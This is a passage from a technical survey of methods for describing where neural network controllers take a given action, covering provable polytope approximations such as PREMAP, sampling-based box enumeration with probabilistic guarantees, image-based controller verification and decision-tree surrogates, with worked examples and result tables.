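With α = 0 the right-hand side is never positive, so the inner polytope is empty. With α = 0.5 the polytope covers 18% of the braking region. With α = 1 the condition becomes d < 0.6v − 0.08, and the polytope covers 67% of the region.

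To find good values of α in a larger network, the program draws random points from the box and estimates the polytope's volume from the share of points that fall inside it. It then adjusts α step by step to increase that volume. For these adjustments, it replaces the count of points inside the polytope with a smooth score for how nearly each point satisfies the inequalities, because the count stays the same under a small change in α unless a point crosses the border.

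### Splitting until the coverage is high enough

One polytope is rarely enough, so PREMAP divides the box and computes new bounds for each part. It always picks the part where the estimated volumes of the polytope and the true action region differ most, and it can divide that part in either of two ways.

An input split cuts the interval of one input in half. PREMAP tries each input and keeps the cut with the largest estimated improvement. For the braking controller, a cut at d = 0.5 raises the coverage from 67% to 79%, while a cut at v = 0.5 raises it to 78%, so d is the better choice. Early in a run, every candidate polytope may still be empty, so PREMAP can't compare cuts by volume. It therefore uses the smooth score here too, which also takes into account whether polytopes have moved closer to the box. In the 2024 tests, this reduced the number of polytopes in the inner approximations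 by 44% on average.

A neuron split separates the inputs that turn a chosen unit on from those that turn it off. If we split the braking controller on the unit for v + d − 1, the lower bound becomes exact and two polytopes cover the region completely. A split on the unit for v − d leaves the coverage at 67%, but that unit is the one that matters for the outer approximation. Over the whole square, the best outer polytope is 2.67 times as large as the braking region, and splitting on the unit for v − d reduces this ratio to 1.13.

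In deeper layers, the border between a neuron's "on" and "off" states bends, and PREMAP replaces it with a flat border that lies between a lower and an upper bound. Neuron splits are necessary for images, which have hundreds of inputs. Input splits usually give shorter descriptions for controllers, because one cut can fix the state of several neurons. For a narrow range of Cartpole states, PREMAP needed three polytopes with input splits and 106 with neuron splits.

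The program stops when the estimated coverage reaches a target or when it reaches its limit on splits. Zhang and colleagues prove that a further split never reduces the covered volume if the bounds are computed without the random optimisation step. An interrupted run still returns a valid but smaller inner approximation.

Linear bounds guarantee that the controller takes the action throughout each inner polytope, regardless of which random points were drawn. The coverage is an estimate based on those points. But because the polytopes do not overlap, adding up their exact volumes would give a proved lower bound on how often the action occurs, which would make it possible to prove a statement that the controller "usually" takes the action.

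### Results on simulated controllers

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested PREMAP with input splits on three networks from simulated control tasks. In Cartpole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, using the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Lunar Lander has eight inputs and four actions, one of which fires the main engine. The Cartpole and Lunar Lander networks each have two hidden layers of 64 units. In Dubins Rejoin, a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units steers an aircraft towards a position near a lead aircraft. The inner approximations had to cover at least 75% of the action region, and the outer ones could be at most 1.25 times the region's size.

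| Task and action | Range that varied | Inner polytopes | Outer polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, push left | Angular velocity −2 to −1 | 25 (13 s) | 1 (2 s) |
| Cartpole, push left | Angular velocity −2 to −0.5 | 42 (20 s) | 8 (6 s) |
| Cartpole, push left | Angular velocity −2 to 0 | 66 (31 s) | 22 (11 s) |
| Lunar Lander, fire main engine | Narrowest velocity range | 18 (14 s) | 1 (2 s) |
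| Lunar Lander, fire main engine | Widest velocity range | 97 (76 s) | 90 (72 s) |
| Dubins Rejoin, first option for rudder and throttle | Vertical position −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 (183 s) | 20 (19 s) |
| Dubins Rejoin, first option for rudder and throttle | Vertical position −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 (590 s) | 43 (42 s) |

In every Cartpole run, the cart's position lay between −1 and 1, its velocity between 0 and 2, and the pole's angle between −0.2 and 0. The polytopes describe the controller only inside these limits. When the range of angular velocity widened from one unit to two, the outer approximation of the same network grew from one polytope to 22. A short description may therefore result from a narrow range of inputs.

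The controller does not necessarily follow one simple rule in the narrow range, even though a single polytope approximates the region there. That polytope is 1.21 times as large as the true region, so the controller pushes right in about 18% of the polytope. An inner approximation of the same region took 25 polytopes and still left out almost a quarter of the region.

On the aircraft networks, PREMAP covered 91% of the action region with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds, while the exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes. These runs used tighter targets of 90% and 1.1 times.

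PREMAP also gives more information than a verifier when a claim fails. For a Cartpole box with angular velocities from −1.642 to 0, the verifier α,β-CROWN found in 7 seconds that the required action does not always occur, which only rules out the claim for the whole box. PREMAP took 4 seconds to find two polytopes where it always does, covering about 95% of the action region. An operator could use these polytopes as always-regions.

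### Working backwards through the layers

Dathathri, Gao and Murray computed inner and outer approximations one layer at a time in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), before linear bounds came into use for this purpose. Their method starts with a condition on the output, such as "left scores higher than right", and looks for a simple condition on the last layer's inputs that holds whenever the output condition does. That condition becomes the target for the layer before, and so on back to the controller's inputs.

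To keep these conditions from becoming too broad to be informative, the program runs the network on sample inputs that lead to other actions and records the values in each layer. It then looks for a condition that includes everything that can lead to the action and excludes all the recorded values. Logicians call such a condition an interpolant. The program proposes one by separating the two groups with flat boundaries, and a verifier checks whether it leaves out anything that can lead to the action. If the verifier finds such an omission, the program adds it to the examples and tries again.

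For a Cartpole network with two hidden layers, each computation took less than five minutes. The outer region for "left" consisted of the states that satisfy at least one of two linear inequalities. The network pushes right in every state that satisfies neither, so those states form a polytope that is an inner approximation for "right". Dathathri and colleagues then replaced the network with the rule for "left", which also reached the maximum score of 200.

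Dathathri and colleagues conclude from the score that the rule closely matches the network's action region. The score is weak evidence for this, because two controllers can both keep a pole upright while choosing different actions in many states. A coverage figure, such as PREMAP reports, would show how close the match is, but they give none for Cartpole. Without one, their two inequalities also do not show that interpolation produces shorter descriptions than PREMAP, which would need fewer polytopes if it had no coverage target to meet. The two methods were also applied to different networks.

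The outer regions can also be used in proofs, however loose they are. To prove that a property holds after every push to the left, it is enough to prove that it holds after a left push from every state in the outer region for "left". Dathathri and colleagues did this for both actions and showed that from any state within 0.1 of the centre in all four inputs, the pole's angular velocity stays within 0.5 after one step. The check took 0.12 seconds. With a limit of 0.3, it returned a starting state from which the velocity might exceed the limit.

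The computation needed for interpolation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but exponentially with the number of units in a layer. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for using linear bounds instead.

### Advances since 2025

PREMAP's rule for choosing which neuron to split has a weakness that shows up in the braking controller. The rule ranks neurons higher the more evenly they divide the sample points between "on" and "off". Both of the controller's neurons divide the square exactly in half, so the rule ranks them equally, even though splitting one raises the inner coverage to 100% and splitting the other doesn't change it.

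*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP. PREMAP2 scores units by how much their approximation loosens the bounds, draws new sample points when a part has too few left, and uses each split to tighten the limits in earlier layers. With neuron splits, it covered 75% of the Lunar Lander region in 30 seconds, compared with PREMAP's 49% in ten minutes. On Cartpole it covered 78% in 21 seconds, compared with 27% in ten minutes. On Dubins Rejoin it covered 46.5% within the time limit, while PREMAP covered nothing.

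These figures overstate the progress for small controllers. Björklund and colleagues made both versions split on neurons, and they note that input splits may suit Cartpole and Dubins Rejoin better. With input splits, PREMAP had already reached 75% on both tasks. The improvement matters more for networks with many inputs, where PREMAP has no good alternative to neuron splits.

PREMAP2 also reports a confidence interval for each volume estimate, which it computes by repeating the estimate on resampled sets of points. With 2,000 points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. Users can give some inputs more weight than others, so that the coverage reflects the states they expect in operation instead of plain volume. If nearly all the weight falls on a small part of the box, few of the random points land there, and the program needs many more points to produce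 a reliable estimate.

Another approach is to build a model whose regions are easy to describe. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) propose a predictor called TRIO, which has several components, each with its own centre. A component's output rises with distance from its centre, and the predictor returns the smallest of these outputs. The inputs for which a component's output is at or below a given threshold form an ellipsoid. The predictor's output is at or below that threshold exactly when at least one component's output is, so the full region is a union of ellipsoids, with at most one per component.

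For example, with one input x, the two components could be |x − 0.2| and 0.1 + 2|x − 0.8|, with a threshold of 0.3. The first component is at most 0.3 for x from −0.1 to 0.5, and the second for x from 0.7 to 0.9, so the region is exactly these two intervals. Replacing multiplication by 2 with a complicated increasing function, even a neural network, would change only the length of the second interval.

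To describe an existing controller with TRIO, an engineer would have to train a TRIO model to imitate it, and the model's regions would be exact only for the imitation. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that a large enough TRIO model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. But a close match may require a great many components, and therefore a long list of ellipsoids.

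### Boxes that people can read and polytopes that fit

A box is easier to read than a polytope because each limit concerns one input and makes sense without the others, but it covers less of the region. Even the largest always-box for the braking controller, with its corner at (0.45, 0.55), covers only 60% of the braking region. Any other corner on the slanted border gives a smaller box. Along the first border line, v = d + 0.1, the area of the box is d(0.9 − d), which grows until d reaches 0.45. Along the second, v = 3d − 0.8, the area is d(1.8 − 3d), which shrinks as d increases beyond 0.45.

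The smallest box around the braking region spans d from 0 to 0.6 and v from 0.1 to 1, and is 1.6 times as large as the region. This exceeds the limit of 1.25 that Zhang and colleagues set for their outer approximations.

More boxes cover more of the braking region, but with diminishing returns. The best single box leaves two triangular gaps. The largest box that fits into such a gap fills half of it and leaves two smaller triangles. Three boxes therefore cover 80% of the region, seven cover 90% and fifteen cover 95%, whereas a single polytope with four corners covers all of it.

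Boxes can fit polytopes much less well as the number of inputs grows. Take the polytope in which every input is at least 0 and all of them add up to at most 1. The largest box inside it lets each of the n inputs range from 0 to 1/n and covers n!/nⁿ of the polytope's volume. That is 50% for two inputs, 9.4% for four, as in Cartpole, and 0.24% for eight, as in Lunar Lander. Action regions need not have this shape, but boxes fit them badly wherever a border slants across many inputs.

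Polytopes fit better, but few people can interpret the inequalities that define them. The condition v > d + 0.1 is still easy to put into words, since it means that the closing speed exceeds the distance by more than 0.1. A Cartpole inequality, however, bounds a weighted sum of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and readers can't work out what the controller will do from any single term. Some of the borders also don't mark a change in action. For example, a neuron split divides the braking region along v + d = 1, but the controller brakes on both sides of that line.

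For Dubins Rejoin, each of the 677 inner polytopes has limits on eight inputs and up to six slanted inequalities, one for each comparison between scores. Writing them all out takes as many as 47,000 numbers, and these cover only one combination of actions in one part of the input space. The network itself has about 70,000 weights and biases.

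## Estimating regions from samples

The polytopes that PREMAP proves for Dubins Rejoin take tens of thousands of numbers to write out. The list of regions can be much shorter if each region may contain a few exceptions, meaning inputs that do not lead to the named action. A program can estimate the share of exceptions by running the controller on random inputs from the region and recording the actions. It doesn't need the weights, so this works for any kind of network. However, "always" then means only that the share of exceptions is below some limit, at a stated confidence and for a stated way of drawing the inputs.

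### What a clean sample supports

If a share p of a box consists of exceptions, one random input misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the braking controller's box with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1, exceptions make up exactly 3% of the area. Ten samples miss them all with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so a ten-sample test would usually make this mixed box look like an always-region. With 100 samples, the probability falls to about 0.05.

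To plan a test, an engineer picks the largest acceptable share p and the largest acceptable chance δ of being fooled, and solves (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ for n:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this gives n = 4,603. If 4,603 random inputs from a box all lead to braking, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the inputs in the box are exceptions. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or its number of input variables. Making δ a hundred times smaller doubles n, while making p ten times smaller multiplies n by about ten. No finite n reduces the upper limit on the share of exceptions to zero.

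The 0.1% limit, like any "usually" statement, depends on how the inputs are weighted. It holds when inputs are sampled uniformly from the whole box, but it can be far too low for the states the car reaches in operation.

Uniform sampling can include states that never occur. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier inputs in a list of numbers called its hidden state, and it can reach only some combinations of those numbers. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collect hidden states from the running controller and train a classifier to recognise feasible ones. Their estimates then describe feasible histories, to the extent that the classifier identifies them correctly.

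### Testing many boxes

The figure of 4,603 samples applies to a single box chosen before sampling. Suppose instead that a program tests 1,000 candidate boxes, of which ten have no exceptions and 990 have exception rates slightly above 0.1%. Each of the 990 has about a 1% chance of passing, so about ten of them pass, along with the ten that have no exceptions. About half of the accepted boxes therefore exceed the 0.1% limit, even though each test had 99% confidence.

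A simple correction divides δ by the number of boxes tested. For 1,000 boxes and an overall confidence of 99%, each test needs 11,508 samples, or two and a half times as many as before.

If a program draws a box to avoid every known exception, testing the box on the same samples will always find no exceptions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers a related case, in which a program adjusts a safety certificate until it fits the sampled states. Its formula requires 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/p samples, where d is the number of quantities the program can adjust. With d = 10, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 29,000 samples. The formula is for convex optimisation problems, so it does not apply directly to a search for boxes. It is easier to test the box on fresh samples drawn after it is fixed.

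### Splitting by sampled outputs

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, built this test into a splitting procedure like Bacci's. Their program, ε-ProVe, first gives the network a single output that is at least 0 wherever the property holds. It then draws n random inputs from a box and records the smallest and largest outputs. If the smallest is at least 0, it labels the box "always", and if the largest is below 0, it labels the box "never". Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each part with new samples.

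Sampling can underestimate the range of a network's outputs, while interval propagation can overestimate it. ε-ProVe splits a box only after finding some inputs that satisfy the property and some that don't, which proves that the box is mixed. It can make mistakes only when it labels a box "always" or "never", and some of those boxes contain exceptions that the samples missed.

To limit those mistakes, Marzari and colleagues use a result on tolerance limits that S. S. Wilks published in 1942. With probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the inputs in the box give an output no lower than the smallest of the n sampled outputs. This fails only if all n samples come from a set of high-output inputs that makes up less than a share R of the box, which happens with probability at most Rⁿ. This is the earlier formula with R = 1 − p, but it applies to the output's value as well as its sign.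 For example, if the lowest brake pressure among the samples is 40%, then with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, the pressure is below 40% in at most a share 1 − R of the box.

A box's purity is the share of it that leads to the named action. Marzari and colleagues required a purity of at least 99.5% in every box, with 99.9% confidence for all the boxes together. A single box would need about 1,380 samples. For up to 10,000 boxes, they calculated 3,250 samples per box and used 3,500. They corrected for the number of boxes the program returns, but should have corrected for the number it tests, since any tested box could have passed by luck. They allowed up to 18 successive cuts, which can produce 524,287 boxes. That many would require 4,006 samples per box, 506 more than they used, so the error matters little in practice.

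They also checked the purity directly. For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe returned 252 boxes in 0.3 seconds, and an exact method found exceptions in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. Both rates are well within the permitted 0.5%. Boxes with these rates have about a 34% and an 18% chance, respectively, of passing a test of 3,500 samples, so it isn't surprising that some passed. The word "always" in a summary would still be wrong for those two boxes.

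The boxes covered most of each target region. On another two-input network, 335 boxes covered 78.5% of the input space, and the exact figure was 79.1%. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took 234 minutes. For a navigation robot with 22 inputs and five actions, the property required the controller to avoid an unsafe action in a potentially dangerous situation, such as an obstacle ahead. ε-ProVe found 845 boxes covering 52.95% of the input space in 75.5 seconds. The true figure, estimated from a million random samples, was 55.93%, so the boxes missed about one twentieth of the region. The sampling took less than half a second, but it gave only a percentage and didn't show where the region lies.

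How the program chooses its cuts greatly affects the length of the list. On one network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, cutting along randomly chosen inputs gave more than 22,000 boxes. Marzari and colleagues preferred to make the cut that best separates the two kinds of sample, which gave 2,462 boxes in 26.9 seconds. Cutting the longest side at the mean of the "always" samples took 39 seconds but would serve a reader better, because it gave only 1,613 boxes with almost the same coverage.

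### What the coverage guarantee requires

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage. If the true region can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least k times the program's finest precision ε, then ε-ProVe covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is now the number of inputs. For k = 10, the guaranteed coverage is 64% with two inputs and 17% with eight. The braking region has slanted borders, so it does not meet this condition.

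The theorem also requires R to be above 1 − εᵈ, because the samples can all miss a small braking region inside a large box. The program then labels the whole box "never" and stops searching it. In a two-input problem, 18 cuts shared evenly between the inputs leave boxes with 1/262,144 of the original area. To satisfy the condition at that precision, each test would need at least 1.8 million samples, instead of 3,500. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the high coverage measured in the experiments at those settings.

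*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) enumerates the unsafe regions of navigation controllers for a ground robot and an aquatic drone, and uses them to build a safety layer that corrects unsafe actions. If the samples miss a small unsafe region, the layer could fail to correct unsafe actions there.

### Collecting boxes from many decision trees

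Each cut in ε-ProVe permanently divides a box, so one poor early cut can split a large always-region into many pieces. In November 2025, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* introduced RF-ProVe, which makes many alternative divisions and keeps the useful boxes from each.

The program runs the controller on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees on the results, giving each tree a different random selection of the data. Each tree applies up to five tests in a row, such as "is d below 0.4?", so the inputs that reach the end of any branch form a box. From each tree, the program takes the boxes whose training samples all lead to the action, draws fresh samples from them, and discards any box where a fresh sample does not lead to the action. It then removes boxes that lie wholly inside others, estimates the coverage with separate samples, and adds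 trees until the coverage reaches the target.

The program ran with the same purity and confidence settings as ε-ProVe. The results for approximating an action region were:

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Measured exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
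| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

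The target for Dubins Rejoin was 90%, and only RF-ProVe reached it. ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunar Lander but returned three and ten times as many boxes, respectively. RF-ProVe's advantage over PREMAP is even greater than it looks from the counts, because PREMAP's regions can have slanted faces while RF-ProVe's are plain boxes. RF-ProVe probably needs fewer regions partly because its boxes can overlap and partly because they can extend slightly past the border.

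Fresh samples make a large difference. Without them, RF-ProVe returned 190 boxes with 3.54% exceptions for Lunar Lander and 308 boxes with 3.43% exceptions for Dubins Rejoin. Many of these boxes had looked pure only because few training samples fell into them.

The stated guarantee has at least two gaps, however. First, a box that already contains 1,378 clean training samples is not tested on fresh samples, even though the training samples helped to choose it. Since the training samples are spread uniformly, such a box takes up about 7% of the input space, so the untested boxes are the largest ones in the summary. Second, 1,378 samples are enough to test a single box, but the paper considers forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If all of them had slightly more than 0.5% exceptions, about 32 would still pass. A test corrected for the number of boxes would need 3,448 samples per box.

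The third gap is that the proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they didn't overlap. Suppose two boxes of volume 1 share 99% of their volume, and all their exceptions lie outside the shared part. If exceptions make up 0.5% of each box, they make up 0.99% of the union, and the figure can be higher with more boxes. More samples, including a final test of the whole union, can close all three gaps. The measured rates in the table suggest that the gaps did little harm in these experiments.

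The conditions for RF-ProVe's coverage theorem are as far from being met in practice as those for ε-ProVe's. For Cartpole's four inputs and trees with five levels, the theorem would require more than 1.4 billion training samples, but the experiment used 20,000.

### Proving a share without a confidence level

A verifier can also prove limits on the share of exceptions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses regression trees to divide the input space and a verifier to classify the pieces. The total probability of the pieces proved safe is a lower limit on the probability that the network behaves safely, and one minus the total probability of the pieces proved unsafe is an upper limit. The program keeps dividing the space until the two limits are close enough.

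In the braking controller's box with 3% exceptions, interval propagation proved that the controller always brakes in two of the four quarters. The share of braking inputs is therefore between 50% and 100%. The linear expression proved the same for a third quarter, which raises the lower limit to 75%. These limits need no confidence level, but they still depend on the input distribution, and they are close together only if the verifier succeeds on most of the space.

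### Regions for controllers that see images

A controller that steers from a camera can have thousands of inputs, and a reader can't interpret a limit on a single pixel. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that account for other visual variation. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with these four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and the first two have a plain meaning. A verifier can then prove statements about ranges of position and heading, but the proofs hold only for images the generator can produce.

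Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead let a network learn the short description. Their method, SEVIN, uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. In their driving simulator, the encoder turns each image of 80 × 64 pixels into eight numbers, which define a point in the latent space. They label each point with a steering action and collect the points for one range of actions, such as all right turns, leaving out those far from the mean. They then form the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing these points, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the decoder and controller together over it.

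Even if all the sampled points belong to one continuous range of actions, their hull can contain points that do not. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that the image decoded from any point in the hull belongs to the same range as the sampled points, because the point is a weighted average of them. But the braking controller does not brake at d = 0.1, v = 0.1 or at d = 0.7, v = 1, and it does brake at their midpoint, d = 0.4, v = 0.55, where N is 0.05. The argument would work if the region for each range of actions were convex, but the method does not ensure this.

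Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, note that the decision regions of deep networks can be non-convex or fall into separate parts. To measure convexity, they take pairs of points with the same predicted class, place ten points along the line between each pair, and count how many also get that class. They found approximate convexity to be common in models for images, sound, text and other data. A convex hull is therefore a reasonable guess at a region, but it may contain points that the network assigns to other classes.

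SEVIN's verifier checks every point in the hull, so a proof that the controller steers right throughout holds for all the decoded images, whether or not the averaging argument is sound. The proof does not establish that all those images show a situation that calls for a right turn. The labels do not establish this either, because Parameshwaran and Wang describe them in one place as the actions recorded from the simulator's autopilot and in another as the controller's own outputs. If the labels are the controller's outputs, the check can describe what the controller does, but it cannot show that a right turn was correct.

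The decoder adds further assumptions, because the proof covers decoded images but a car receives camera images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output by at most a small amount, and they aim for about 1%. They can measure this change on the images they have, but reconstructing a new image with an unfamiliar object may remove detail that matters for steering. Even if the assumption holds, a proof that the decoded images give a steering value of at least 0 allows the original images to give values slightly below 0. To rule this out, the verifier would have to prove a margin larger than the change in output that reconstruction can cause. The statement also doesn't cover images that the encoder places outside the hull.

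Katz and colleagues tested the corresponding assumption by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. This distance measures how well the generator covers the training images, but two images can be close pixel by pixel and still lead to different actions. SEVIN's assumption is about the actions themselves, which makes it more relevant to a region summary.

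Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers. On unaltered images, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both, in less than a second each. After they retrained the autoencoder with brighter, darker or blurred images, α,β-CROWN proved 45 of 50. They label the other five "UNSAT", by which they mean only that the tool did not prove the property. Checks on the full images took about ten times as long, but they covered small changes to individual images, so the two sets of proofs apply to different inputs.

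A hull in the latent space is also hard to describe in words. Its eight coordinates have no names, and the only readable label is the action that selected the points, so the description amounts to saying that the controller steers right on images that resemble those where it steers right. Katz and colleagues can state their regions in metres from the centre line and degrees of heading because they fixed the meaning of those two inputs before training the generator.

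## Learning regions by imitating the controller

The regions so far came from examining the network itself. Regions can also come from a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. This usually gives a much shorter list, but the surrogate's regions may differ from the network's.

### From recorded actions to leaves

The program runs the controller on many states, records its action in each, and fits a decision tree to these records. Each leaf of the tree specifies an action, and the states that reach a leaf form a region. The region is a box if every test on the path to the leaf involves a single input variable.

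To choose a question, the widely used algorithm CART looks for the cut that makes the actions on each side as uniform as possible. One measure of this is the Gini impurity,

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

where p_k is the share of states with action k. It is 0 when all the states have the same action. For states spread evenly over the braking controller's input square, the impurity is 0.447. A cut at v = 0.5 lowers the average for the two sides to 0.384, while a cut at d = 0.5 lowers it to 0.258, so the cut on d is better. Cutting the half with small d again, at v = 0.35, gives a tree with three leaves:

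| Leaf | Tree's action | Share of the leaf where the network does the same |
|---|---|---|
| d at most 0.5, v above 0.35 | Brake | 89.6% |
| d at most 0.5, v at most 0.35 | Do not brake | 82.1% |
| d above 0.5 | Do not brake | 97.0% |

The tree brakes if and only if d is at most 0.5 and v is above 0.35. This rule does not hold for the network, which does not brake at d = 0.5, v = 0.4 but does brake at d = 0.1, v = 0.3.

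A leaf must be checked against the network before it can be treated as a statement about the network, as RF-ProVe does with its candidate boxes. Here a verifier would find exceptions in all three leaves, so the program would have to shrink them or split them further. Sampling could still support the weaker claim that the controller usually brakes in the first leaf (in 90% of its area).

Some surrogates put a formula in each leaf to give a continuous action, such as a force. The verifier then has to bound the difference between the formula and the network's output throughout the leaf. A small average error on test data is not enough, because the error can still be large in a few states.

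### Agreement depends on which states count

The tree agrees with the network on 92% of the input square, which is its fidelity when every point is weighted equally. But a car that slows down above the braking border and speeds up below it will spend much of its time near that border. If its states were spread evenly over the box with d from 0.3 to 0.5 and v from 0.35 to 0.55, the fidelity would be only 28%, because the tree brakes everywhere in this box and the network brakes in only 28% of it.

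The opposite error is also possible. On an empty road, d may never fall below 0.6. A tree with a single leaf, "do not brake", then agrees with the network in every state the car visits. Over the whole square, it agrees on only 66% of inputs and misses every input for which the network brakes.

Researchers often also report the return, the total reward the surrogate collects when it controls the system in place of the network. As with Dathathri and colleagues' rule for Cartpole, a high return does not show that the surrogate chooses the same actions as the network.

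### Learning from costly mistakes

If a surrogate learns only from states that the network visits, one mistake can take the system to a state the network never reaches. The surrogate has no training examples there, so further mistakes become more likely. Dataset aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, reduces this problem. It lets the surrogate control the system, records the states reached, adds them to the training data with the network's action in each, and retrains the surrogate.

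In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama combined this loop with a weighting of states in a method called VIPER. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the network afterwards, V(s) is the expected return from following the network right away, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong action could cost.

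Suppose that in one state braking has a Q-value of 10 and not braking has one of 9.9, while in another the values are 10 and −90. If the network brakes in both, the states' weights are 0.1 and 100. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights, so it draws the second state 1,000 times as often as the first.

This makes the tree a better controller, but it can make its leaves worse descriptions of the network. Training gives little weight to states where either action would do, so a leaf covering them may name the action the network doesn't choose. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) also point out two practical limits of VIPER. Its trees test one input at a time, which makes them large, and its weights require Q-values, which not every controller has.

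### Tilted cuts and a formula in each leaf

ORCAID extracts rules from controllers with continuous outputs. Its trees can cut along a weighted sum of inputs, so its regions are polytopes. For the braking controller, one tilted cut along v = d + 0.1 gives 93.25% fidelity, more than the two upright cuts above. Adding a second cut along v = 3d − 0.8 makes the tree match the controller exactly.

The program begins by running the controller and scaling its continuous inputs to between 0 and 1. A controller visits some states, such as those near the start of a run, far more often than others. To keep these frequent states from dominating the data, ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters and keeps only the centre of each. It then picks centres at random, adds a little noise to them and records the network's action at the resulting points. The training data therefore cover the visited states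 and their surroundings, but the leaves together cover the whole input space, so some leaves extend into areas where ORCAID has never queried the network.

ORCAID scores a cut by fitting a linear formula for the action on each side and averaging the two squared errors, weighted by the number of points. There are infinitely many tilted cuts, so it starts by drawing planes through randomly chosen states and keeps the best one. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. Each final leaf gets one formula per action variable, and ORCAID drops inputs that barely affect the error.

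Neighbouring leaves often need nearly the same formula. ORCAID tries a single formula on each pair and merges the two leaves if the error stays below a limit or rises by less than 5% in both. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, merging left only two rules. In one region the force is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the scaled position and v the scaled velocity. Together they performed as well as the network.

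All these steps run inside a DAgger loop, which adds states to the training data where the surrogate's action is far from the network's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the components by removing them one at a time. On a simulated swimmer, using a tree with two levels of cuts, removing the loop reduced the surrogate's return from 90% to 72% of the network's. On a pendulum, removing the loop made no difference, but replacing the formulas with constant actions reduced the return from 88% to 65% of the network's.

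They tested ORCAID on nine simulated control tasks with up to 17 inputs and six action variables. The table compares it with plain decision trees, also trained with DAgger, and with Cubist, an older program that puts linear formulas in its rules but can split on only one input at a time. Each cell gives the share of the network's return that the method achieved, its mean squared error on test data (in thousandths), and its size, which is the number of coefficients and conditions a reader would have to look at.

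| Task | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% / 17 / 24 | 99% / 20 / 185 | 97% / 22 / 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 24 / 59 | 93% / 37 / 1,625 | 95% / 21 / 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% / 71 / 316 | 39% / 102 / 4,099 | 88% / 64 / 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% / 15 / 19 | 85% / 7 / 848 | 82% / 8 / 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% / 12 / 146 | 5% / 42 / 4,147 | 69% / 12 / 1,595 |
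| Reacher | 80% / 3 / 457 | 56% / 7 / 3,328 | 81% / 2 / 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90% / 59 / 62 | 95% / 58 / 2,384 | 101% / 36 / 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% / 51 / 720 | 17% / 56 / 4,238 | 86% / 46 / 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% / 51 / 3,215 | 47% / 72 / 6,032 | 85% / 42 / 7,500 |

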